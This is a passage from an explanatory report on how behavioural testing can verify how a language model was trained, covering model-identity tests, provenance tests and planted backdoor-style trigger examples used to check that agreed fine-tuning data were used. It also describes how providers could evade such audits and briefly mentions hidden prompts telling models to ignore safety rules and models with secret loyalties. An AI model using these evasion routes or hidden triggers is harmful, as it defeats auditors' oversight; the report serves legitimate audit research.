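# What behavioural testing can and cannot verify about how an AI model was trained

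## What an agreed training procedure is and what an auditor can see

An agreed training procedure is a set of commitments a developer makes about which existing model it will start from, which data it will use, and which training steps and settings it will apply. The developer makes them to another party, such as a customer paying for a custom model, a regulator, or a publisher that licenses its archive for a single purpose. An auditor who later checks whether the developer kept these commitments often cannot watch the training or read its records, and has only the finished model, which takes in text and produces text. Behavioural evaluation judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, and it can confirm some of the commitments far better than others.

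### How a deployed model comes about

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, broken into word fragments (tokens), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Training the model means adjusting its weights.

Most of the adjustment to a model's weights happens in pre-training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand questions, each with the answer the developer wants. It can use the same mechanism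 as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts of its own rather than being given an answer to copy. A grader (a person, a second model, or a program that checks whether some code runs) scores the attempts, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and use one of them in the product.

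Users don't interact with the weights alone, though. The developer usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input. Serving software then draws each token from the model's probabilities, with settings that control how random the choice is. It may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization), filter inputs and outputs, and connect the model to tools such as a search engine.

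Any of these layers can change the output. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to pick a lock. The developer may have fine-tuned it on refusals, rewarded refusals during reinforcement learning, added a line about locks to the system prompt, or put a filter in front of a model that would have answered. Or the model may lack the knowledge. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing evaluators the system prompt because without it they can mistake a safety instruction for a missing ability. It also notes that the software that lets a model act in several steps can alter its performance considerably while the weights stay the same. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study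 filters separately from the model.

The layers also change over time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list practical obstacles for evaluators, including providers that substitute quantized or weaker models under heavy load without telling anyone, and model updates during an evaluation that invalidate the results so far. A change in behaviour within a few days may therefore have nothing to do with training.

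### Why different training can produce the same behaviour

Different training histories don't always leave distinguishable marks on a model, and fitting a straight line to points shows why. The least-squares line for the three points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) has a slope of one half and crosses the vertical axis at one half. The line for just two points, (1, 1) and (3, 2), is identical. Someone who has only the line cannot work out which points produced it, or even how many there were.

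Large neural networks are more complex than lines and retain traces of particular training examples, which is why some of the tests in later sections work. But information is still lost at each step from data to behaviour. Different data can produce nearly the same weights, and different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged. Even models that compute different functions may differ only on inputs that nobody tries.

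A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible inputs that are 100 tokens long. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes it intractable to understand a model completely from its inputs and outputs alone, so evaluators have to use rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try.

### One agreement, five claims

The rest of this report uses one simple case. A developer agrees to fine-tune a named base model on 10,000 agreed examples and nothing else, and to deploy the resulting model. The examples might be an insurer's exchanges with the people it covers.

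A departure is any difference between the training that the parties agreed and the training that took place. Here the developer might depart from the agreement in three ways:

- It skips part of the data. This need not be fraud; a file may have failed to load.
- It adds a few dozen harmful examples. Forty of them would make up 0.4 percent of the total.
- It serves a different model, perhaps because a smaller one costs less to run.

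"The developer did what it agreed to do" is too coarse a statement to test. It breaks up into five claims, and an auditor may have good evidence for one and none for its neighbour:

1. The model that the auditor tests is the model that the developer deploys.
2. That model comes from the named base model.
3. The developer used the agreed data.
4. The developer used nothing else.
5. The developer followed the agreed steps and settings.

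If the developer skips some of the agreed data, its claim to have used that data is false, but its claim to have added nothing else is still true. Adding the forty harmful examples falsifies only the second claim. If the developer sends the auditor to the properly trained model and its customers to a cheaper one, everything the auditor learns may be correct but not apply to the model customers use.

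Some of these claims are about what the developer did, and others are about what it did not do. If the developer trained on the agreed examples, the model should show specific effects that the auditor can test for, such as an unusual readiness to reproduce the examples' phrasing. The auditor can likewise test whether the model descends from the named base model by looking for similarities between the two models. The claim that the developer used nothing else predicts no particular behaviour, so the auditor must first guess what somebody might have added and then which inputs would reveal it. One successful guess refutes the claim, but no number of failed guesses establishes it, as the section on clean results explains.

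Some of the remaining claims are about what the developer did, such as "three passes over the data at this learning rate", and others are about what it did not do, such as "no further round of reinforcement learning afterwards". Even the claim about the deployed model implies that the developer did not swap the model while the auditor wasn't querying it.

Auditors of whole companies face the same problem. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system and training run the "completeness problem". In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations for assessments on its premises. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess a claim that OpenAI's training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers' intentions. This is an absence claim, and nobody involved proposes to settle it with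 queries alone. According to the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo is to receive training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training.

### What an auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can see depends on their access. Casper and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for access in 2024, borrowing part of it from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can query a model but can't see its weights or internal computations, while one with white-box access can inspect both. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each token. Casper and colleagues added a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, which means access to documents and staff.

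| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions; manual and automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the ability to fine-tune | Stronger automated attacks; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Documents and staff | Training data, code, settings, internal test results, interviews | Review of the data and methods themselves; better-aimed tests |

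White-box access does not include the bottom row, so an auditor may have every weight of a model and still have no list of the data it was trained on. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, evaluating the data requires outside-the-box access, even for an auditor who has all the weights. For the agreement about 10,000 examples, this boundary matters more than any other in the scheme.

Researchers also define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw written reasoning and its intermediate checkpoints as things an evaluator may receive under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class the written reasoning as grey-box. "The auditor had black-box access" can therefore describe quite different engagements. Charnock and colleagues try to reduce this ambiguity by grading information and time separately from access to the model. At the minimal level for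 training data, the developer names the topics it excluded and the subject areas that fine-tuning covered. In the running example, the developer might disclose "insurance correspondence", which would be accurate with or without forty harmful examples in the set. Evaluators can query the dataset itself only at the comprehensive level.

Most outside testers get little more than the access in the top row of the table. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary audit of a leading proprietary system that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access through a programming interface and rarely if ever received training data. Outside testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate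 for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of two Claude models from 2025 had one week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how those evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

One earlier exception was the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, for which Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. More ambitious arrangements followed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Depending on what each assessment requires, OpenAI may give them access that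 includes checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers.

The terms are narrower than that list suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, with OpenAI deciding on any further request. It states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Evaluators with deep access also may not be able to publish everything they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted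 most of the evidence they had found most informative.

In these programmes, assessors examine the safety of the most advanced models from two very large companies. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier fine-tuned a model on the right 10,000 examples should expect only black-box access unless the contract provides for more.

### Reading a test result

A black-box auditor works with samples, because most deployed models give varying answers to the same input. Suppose the auditor suspects that the developer is serving a specific cheaper model instead of the agreed one. For one prompt, the agreed model writes "customer" half the time and "client" the other half, while the cheaper model writes "customer" more often. The auditor sends the prompt to the live service 20 times and gets "customer" 16 times.

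To test this statistically, the auditor starts by assuming that the service runs the agreed model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the true rate is one half, getting 16 or more out of 20 is as likely as getting 16 or more heads in 20 fair coin tosses. This happens about 0.6 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.006.

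The auditor should fix a cut-off before counting, say 15 or more. An honest developer will reach it by chance 2.1 percent of the time, and these cases are false alarms. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real departure. If the cheaper model writes "customer" 80 percent of the time, the power is 80 percent. If it does so 60 percent of the time, the power is only 13 percent, and the test will usually miss the swap. Increasing the number of queries to 200, with a cut-off of 115, raises the power in the second case to nearly 80 percent while keeping the false alarm rate at about 2 percent.

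The probability that a developer who fails a test is innocent depends partly on how many developers cheat, so a p-value of 0.006 does not mean a 0.6 percent chance of innocence. If ten of 1,000 developers audited with the 20-query test have swapped in the more distinctive model, the test catches about eight of them. It also flags about twenty of the 990 honest developers, so most of those flagged have done nothing wrong. A second round of fresh queries would clear nearly all of the twenty and still catch six of the eight. Running many different tests also makes false alarms more likely. An honest developer who faces a hundred independent tests, each with a 2.1 percent false alarm rate, has an 88 percent chance of failing at least one. The auditor can make the cut-off stricter, but that lowers the power.

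The power of a test also depends on which departure from the agreed procedure it is meant to detect. The auditor could calculate power above only by naming a substitute model and its habits of wording. The auditor cannot calculate it for the claim that the developer used nothing else until someone specifies what else the developer might have used.

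## Checking that the model tested is the model deployed, and where it came from

An auditor has to establish the model's identity first, because every later test depends on it. In the insurance example, this means checking two of the five claims, that the tested model is the deployed one and that it comes from the named base model.

At least some resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8 percent of the services failed a check of their model's identity. One service that advertised GPT-5 gave answers characteristic of GLM-4-9B, a small model.

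### Comparing a service with a reference copy

The most direct check requires a reference copy, which is a copy of the agreed model running on a machine the auditor trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples from the service with samples from the copy. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Their main experiments used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
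2. Send the prompts to the service and to the copy, about ten times each and with the same settings, and keep the first 50 tokens of every answer. This yields 250 answers from each source.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance depends on a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues score two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. To calculate the distance, they add the average score for two answers from the copy to the average score for two answers from the service, then subtract twice the average score for one answer from the copy and one from the service. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

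The "customer" or "client" prompt from the previous section shows how this works. The agreed model writes each word half the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.5. If a substitute writes "customer" 80 percent of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²). An answer from one model matches an answer from the other with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For two identical models, it would be zero.

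Samples are noisy, so the measured distance between even identical models is rarely exactly zero. To estimate how large a distance random variation alone can produce, a program pools the 500 answers, then repeatedly reassigns them to the two groups at random and recomputes the distance. If 10 of 1,000 random groupings produce a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01.

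At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against altered versions of five open models. Some versions were quantized, and others carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full precision.

Commercial services often return plain text instead of tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which lowers the test's statistical power. For Llama-3.1 8B, the character version of the test always detected 4-bit compression and swaps for models from other families. It detected swaps for two closely related models about three times in four, and 8-bit compression only 7 percent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

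In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (access points for a particular model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together.ai passed every test even though it disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass doesn't rule out mild compression. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together.ai, but according to the paper, the company did not see the work before publication.

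### Providers that recognise test queries

A provider can easily spot someone sending the same odd prompt ten times. It could answer those queries with the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* for this situation. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and sends each to the service only once. The reference copy answers each prompt 100 times.

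The auditor then measures how typical the service's answers are of the copy. At each token in an answer, the copy ranks all possible tokens by probability. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up of the copy's top choices scores low. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100 scores. Over 100 prompts, the positions of the service's scores should spread evenly from lowest to highest, and a standard statistical test checks whether they do.

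Zhu and colleagues varied the share of queries that went to a substitute from zero to 100 percent and averaged their test's power, or probability of detecting the substitution, over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the test averaged 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of queries. Both tests failed on the 8-bit versions of two of the three models. Zhu and colleagues' test averaged at least 0.86 against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

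The rank test needs the copy's token probabilities, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model whose weights are secret. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose the substitute.

Partial substitution is harder to detect because many queries never reach the substitute. If a provider sends 5 percent of requests to a cheaper model, 20 queries have a 36 percent chance of all reaching the genuine one. With 64 queries, the chance falls to 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues ask models for random digits, which different models produce with different biases. They typically needed about 64 queries to detect a 5 percent share and 8 to detect a 40 percent share. Halving the share merely doubles the number of queries needed only if a single answer can reveal the substitute, and quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap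 heavily.

In a stricter test with 80 queries and a 30 percent share, Zhang and colleagues detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases where there was no substitution. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of commercial models. The researchers excluded the other 54 pairs as too hard to distinguish, often because the models were closely related. Yet a provider trying to cut costs might well substitute a cheaper model from the same family.

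Requests for random digits look nothing like insurance questions, so a provider watching for audits could pick them out. Zhang and colleagues also cite work showing that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

### What output-only tests could not detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the existing methods against providers that want to avoid detection. Each method that relied on text alone had a serious gap:

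- **Classifiers.** Programs trained to recognise a model's style could not distinguish 8-bit versions from the originals. Their accuracy was between 48 and 52 percent, no better than a coin toss. Earlier work had reported about 98 percent for telling different models apart.
- **Asking the model what it is.** Models gave at most their family name and developer, and a system prompt could often make them give a false name.
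- **Benchmarks.** Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge exam and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent. A provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send them to the genuine model.
- **Model equality testing.** Power stayed below 20 percent against 8-bit versions of small models. It was higher for two 70-billion-parameter models, but fell to the false alarm rate when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version.

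Comparing outputs word for word is not a reliable way to check that the model tested is the model deployed. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 queries to various services and to their own copies of two models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because providers use different software and because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable.

Token probabilities are much more informative than text. Cai and colleagues found that they can reveal even quantization, although they also shift slightly between software versions and chips. But as of March 2025, several major providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not return them.

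The strongest option they discuss is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which code and weights it is running. In their trial on a busy server, it reduced throughput by less than 3 percent. But the provider has to agree to install it, and the proof identifies the weights but doesn't show how the developer trained them.

### Detecting a change between two versions

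Even a correct identification applies only to the period of the test. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep checking by comparing the current version of a model with an earlier, approved one. The auditor chooses a behaviour that a program can score from 0 to 1, such as toxicity, and scores both versions' answers to the same prompts.

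The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the two versions' scores differ in some consistent way. A small neural network learns from the earlier answers and chooses each bet. If the versions behave alike, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor reports a change if the gambler reaches $20.

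This guarantee holds however often the auditor checks the running total, whereas repeating an ordinary test every week would produce more and more false alarms. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which reduces every payout so that small differences don't trigger a report.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each along the way. For the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

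An insurer could use this test to check whether its chatbot has become ruder since January. But the test can't detect changes that don't affect the chosen score, or a deviation that was already present in January.

### Tracing a model to its base model

An equality test looks for any difference between two models, but a test of descent has to tolerate differences because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) therefore look for unusual similarity. They send the models short random prompts with no obvious continuation and record the most likely next token. They then calculate how often the suspect model agrees with the proposed parent and with control models that are not its ancestors. The suspect must agree with the proposed parent more often than with any control, by a margin that is statistically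 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the insurer's chatbot agrees with the named base model on 60 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 50 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time with 100 prompts, but less than once in 100,000 times with 1,000 prompts. The auditor can reuse the answers from the base model and the controls, so later audits need new queries only to the suspect model.

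Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 public models. Between 90 and 95 percent of the parent–child pairs it identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true pairs. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had altered them to evade the test. Heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance between parent and child, causing the method to miss the pair. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same next-token measure, along with a comparison of the answers' meanings.

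The larger problem is that models can resemble each other without one descending from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* with Pythia, a family of open research models. Two sibling models, trained separately on nearly the same data, agreed on 80 percent of prompts. One of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77 percent, and with unrelated controls on 49 to 65 percent. The test would have misidentified the siblings as parent and child, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from text that the models had probably trained on, not from random sequences, so the example doesn't establish how common the error is. Still, a developer that promised one base model and used its sibling might pass. Including known siblings among the controls would reduce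 this risk.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test relies on language models remembering examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Traces of the training order survive fine-tuning. Developers normally shuffle pre-training data, so a model trained separately should not remember the base model's late examples any better than its early ones.

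The auditor takes a random sample of the base model's training examples, measures the log probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between these values and the examples' positions in the training order. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so it helps to subtract the log probabilities that an independent reference model assigns to the same texts. Because the training order was shuffled randomly, the p-value is exact whatever the data contain, provided the reference model really is independent.

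The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but enough text makes them easy to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo (another open family) and obtained p-values of at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. Three small Pythia models gave no clear signal, and all three had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also exposed an apparent labelling error from a model's outputs alone. According to its documentation, a Pythia model that researchers often use was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. Its outputs did not correlate significantly with the order of that version, but they did correlate with the order of the version that still had duplicates (p-value about 10^-60).

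Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, and that this would have cost about $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. If the service returns only text, the auditor can send the beginning of each training example and record whether the model continues with the correct token. In a trial on OLMo, one attempt at each of three million examples gave a p-value of 0.00016.

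The main obstacle is access to the training data and the order in which it was used. Both are available for Pythia and OLMo, but many developers keep them secret for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Without such disclosure, the base model's developer can run the test privately, but the auditor has to trust the result.

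### Applying the tests to the insurance example

To check which model the insurer's customers use, the auditor needs a copy of the fine-tuned model. If the auditor used the public base model instead, an honest developer would fail the comparison because the test would detect the fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, and the agreement calls for 10,000.

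| What the auditor has | What the auditor can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted copy of the fine-tuned model | Whether the service's answers differ detectably from the copy's | Mild compression; occasional substitution; how the developer trained the copy |
| The service's answers from an earlier date | Whether its behaviour has changed since then | Whether it was the right model to begin with |
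| The base model and several controls | Whether the service resembles the base model more than it resembles the controls | Whether the developer used a close sibling; what it did in fine-tuning |
| The base model's ordered training data | Whether the service is independent of the base model's training run | What the developer did in fine-tuning |

If the auditor has a trusted copy of the model, a passed test is good evidence that the deployed model is not a complete swap from another family. But the copy usually comes from the developer. If the developer sends the auditor the wrong model and also deploys that model, the two will match. A signed record of checkpoints, discussed in a later section, can tie the copy to a particular training run.

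Without a copy, the auditor can still test which base model the deployed model descends from and watch for later changes, but can't directly confirm that customers get the agreed fine-tuned model. A collection of fingerprints from commercial models might reveal an off-the-shelf substitute, but it can't confirm the identity of a custom model that nobody has sampled before. Tests of descent also provide no evidence about which 10,000 examples the developer used, though planted examples can help with that.

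### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

A service can fail an equality test because of compression, a new system prompt, fine-tuning or a different model, but also because of trivial faults. Zhu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' test to check a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, and the test flagged it every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21 percent of the time.

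Differences between honest services are also common. Zhang and colleagues compared providers offering the same open model and could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in the low-level software that runs the calculations. An auditor who treated every difference as a breach of the training agreement would accuse many developers who had trained the model as promised.

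The auditor can narrow down the cause by altering the copy. If compressing it to 4 bits makes the difference disappear, compression is a plausible explanation. If adding the developer's system prompt makes the difference disappear, the weights may be unchanged. But several changes can have similar effects, and the auditor can test only the explanations they think of. Until the developer provides its serving configuration, the auditor can report that the outputs differ but not that the developer broke the training agreement.

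### Why a small change can go undetected

These tests combine results from a limited set of prompts, so they can miss changes that affect few requests. If a change affects one request in 10,000, an auditor who sends 100 typical prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including an affected one, and one odd answer among 100 would barely alter the combined result. Repeating the same prompts doesn't help if the change affects none of them.

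Fine-tuning often affects a model's behaviour beyond the subject of the training data, which could help the auditor. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on code and could still detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. The forty harmful examples in the insurance case might leave a similar trace, but the auditor would need something to compare it with. The developer's copy would match the service because it contains the effects of the same examples. The base model would differ from the service even if the developer had been honest, so that difference would not show dishonesty.

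A useful comparison would require a second model, trained only on the agreed 10,000 examples. But two training runs on those same examples with different random seeds would produce somewhat different models, and the effect of forty examples would have to be distinguishable from that variation. Some deliberate changes are even harder to find. Researchers have built models with a secret loyalty that barely changes their ordinary outputs.

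## Testing whether agreed data were used in training

A client can hide a few distinctive examples in the data before handing it over, then check whether the finished model has learned what they teach. If it has, this is nearly conclusive evidence that the developer trained on at least some of the data, and it is the strongest evidence about training that behavioural testing can provide. An auditor can also test for the use of data without such examples, but the signal is weaker and the developer can dispute the result more easily.

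### How planted examples work

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, call their version of this method vTune. They designed it to catch a provider that charges for fine-tuning but returns the base model unchanged or trains on only part of the data. Each planted example pairs a trigger, here a phrase at the end of a question, with a signature, an unlikely phrase at the start of the answer. The client does the following:

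1. Show a sample of the data to a strong language model and ask it to write a prompt for generating unpredictable text that suits the data.
2. Give that prompt to a second model, which writes one trigger and one signature. It keeps lengthening the signature until the phrase is improbable enough.
3. Copy some of the examples, add the trigger to each question and the signature to each answer, and shuffle the copies into the data.
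4. After training, send the planted questions to the model and count the answers that begin with the exact signature.
5. Calculate how likely that count would be if the provider had not trained on the planted examples.

In the insurance case, a planted question might ask how to claim for a burst pipe and end with "as the heron noted on Tuesday". The planted answer would begin "Copper weather keeps its own receipts" and then explain the claims process as usual. All the planted examples use the same two phrases.

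A provider that skipped the training would have to guess the signature. Zhang, Pal and colleagues assume that it knows which model and prompt produced the signature, and that it always guesses the phrase they were most likely to produce. Suppose this guess is correct with probability *q*. With 50 planted questions and a pass mark of five matches, their p-value is the probability that at least five of 50 independent guesses are correct. This is the sum of C(50, *j*) × *q*^*j* × (1 − *q*)^(50 − *j*) for *j* from 5 to 50.

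The formula treats the 50 answers as independent guesses, which is wrong when all the planted examples share one signature. A provider that guessed the signature would match all 50 times, so the probability of passing by luck is *q*, however many questions the client asks. The p-values in the paper appear to be estimates of *q* anyway, since they are about as small for a dataset with 36 planted examples as for one with 470. They come from a sample of 1,600 phrases, so the true values could be higher, but even values a billion times higher would rule out luck.

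### Results on open models and OpenAI's service

Zhang, Pal and colleagues tested vTune on seven datasets of between 7,200 and 87,400 examples. In most of them, planted examples made up about 0.5 percent of the data. The p-values ranged from 9.9 × 10^-34 to 6.8 × 10^-46. The activation rate, meaning the share of planted questions that produced the signature, was usually high in both of the small open models for which the paper lists it:

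| Dataset | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 98% |
| Chatbot conversations | 99% | 100% |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 88% | 99% |
| Summaries of Japanese news | 61% | 36% |
| Medical exam questions | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | 92% | 60% |

The base models had no measurable chance of producing the signatures. The fine-tuned models did not produce them in 100 trials without the trigger, and they generally did their intended tasks about as well as models trained without planted examples.

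The models needed very few planted examples. When Zhang, Pal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on recipes, one or two planted examples had no effect, while five produced the signature every time. This was true for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the result depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data.

The client does not need the weights for any of this. Zhang, Pal and colleagues sent recipe and mathematics datasets, each with 1,500 examples, to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and requested three passes over the data. Every planted question produced its signature. This confirms that OpenAI trained both models on planted examples, but not that it used the other data or made three passes, so the test does not fully support their conclusion that OpenAI was performing the service as stated.

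### Why a provider can skip most of the data and pass

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 10,000 examples are planted, and the provider saves money by training on a random 30 percent of them. The 3,000 examples it uses will include 15 planted ones on average, and there is a 99.98 percent chance that they include at least five. If five are enough to teach the model the signature, as they were in the recipe experiment, the provider will almost certainly pass the test.

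The model learns a general rule, to answer the trigger with the signature, and can apply it to all 50 planted questions, including the 35 or so that the provider never trained on. A stricter pass mark may therefore not help. Even a provider that trained on only a tenth of the data would have about a 57 percent chance of including five or more planted examples.

The paper's own analysis of partial training is more reassuring. Zhang, Pal and colleagues assume that a provider passes only if the part of the data it uses contains enough of the planted examples themselves. With 50 planted examples among 10,000, they calculate that a provider would need to use about 35 percent of the data for a 1 percent chance of passing, and 51 percent for an even chance. By this method, a provider using 30 percent would pass about 0.2 percent of the time.

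Two assumptions explain the gap. The analysis uses a pass mark of 50 percent, or 25 examples, but the experiments used 10 percent, or five. With the lower mark, the paper's method also gives the provider a 99.98 percent chance of passing. More importantly, counting the planted examples that remain makes sense only if the model has to learn each one separately, but here they all teach the same thing.

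Using several triggers would make the test more sensitive to missing data. The insurer could divide the 50 planted examples among ten pairs of trigger and signature, with five examples for each pair. The experiments don't show whether three or four examples are enough to teach a signature. Even if three are enough, a provider using 30 percent of the data would teach the model only one or two of the ten signatures on average, and would have about a 1.4 percent chance of teaching it at least five. The insurer could also put a separate pair in each data file to check whether any file failed to load. Neither design would reliably reveal that the provider had skipped a random tenth of the data. A client would also have to try the designs out first, since five examples may be too few for some models and subjects.

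### Whether a provider can find the planted examples

A low p-value means the provider would be unlikely to pass by guessing, but the provider has the data and may be able to find the planted examples. If it can, it can train on those alone and pass without using the rest of the data.

Zhang, Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious patterns in the training data. It found the planted phrases only in a set of 100 examples, ten of them planted, and failed on all the larger datasets. This failure is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a provider can now use far more capable models.

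They also tried searching for phrases that recur at the start of answers, where the signatures are. They measured how much of the data a provider would have to train on, starting with examples containing the most common phrases, before reaching a planted one. With three-word phrases, it would need nearly all the data. With ten-word phrases, it would need 49 percent of the medical questions, but only 0.5 percent of the recipes and the Wikipedia questions. The 0.5 percent is about the share of examples that were planted, so the search led almost directly to them. The researchers consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know the signature's length. But a provider could easily try several lengths and train on the top results from each.

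Insurance letters contain many stock phrases that might hide a signature. Using ten signatures instead of one would also make each less frequent.

### What a pass or a failure means

A pass is excellent evidence that the model learned from planted examples, as long as the client kept the signature secret from everyone but the provider. It gives little information about how much of the other data the provider used and none about what the provider added. Adding the forty harmful examples from the first section would leave the signature intact. Zhang, Pal and colleagues also note that vTune can't confirm how many times the provider trained on the data, or distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small set of additional weights.

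A provider that did the agreed training can still fail the test. On the Japanese summaries, Llama 2 7B gave the signature for only 36 percent of planted questions even after that training. It still passed easily, but a model that learned the signature slightly less well, or was trained for fewer passes, might not have. An honest provider might also remove the planted examples while cleaning the data, since they look like errors, or run an output filter that deletes the unusual opening sentence. The client should ask about both before alleging a breach.

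### Testing for data that nobody marked

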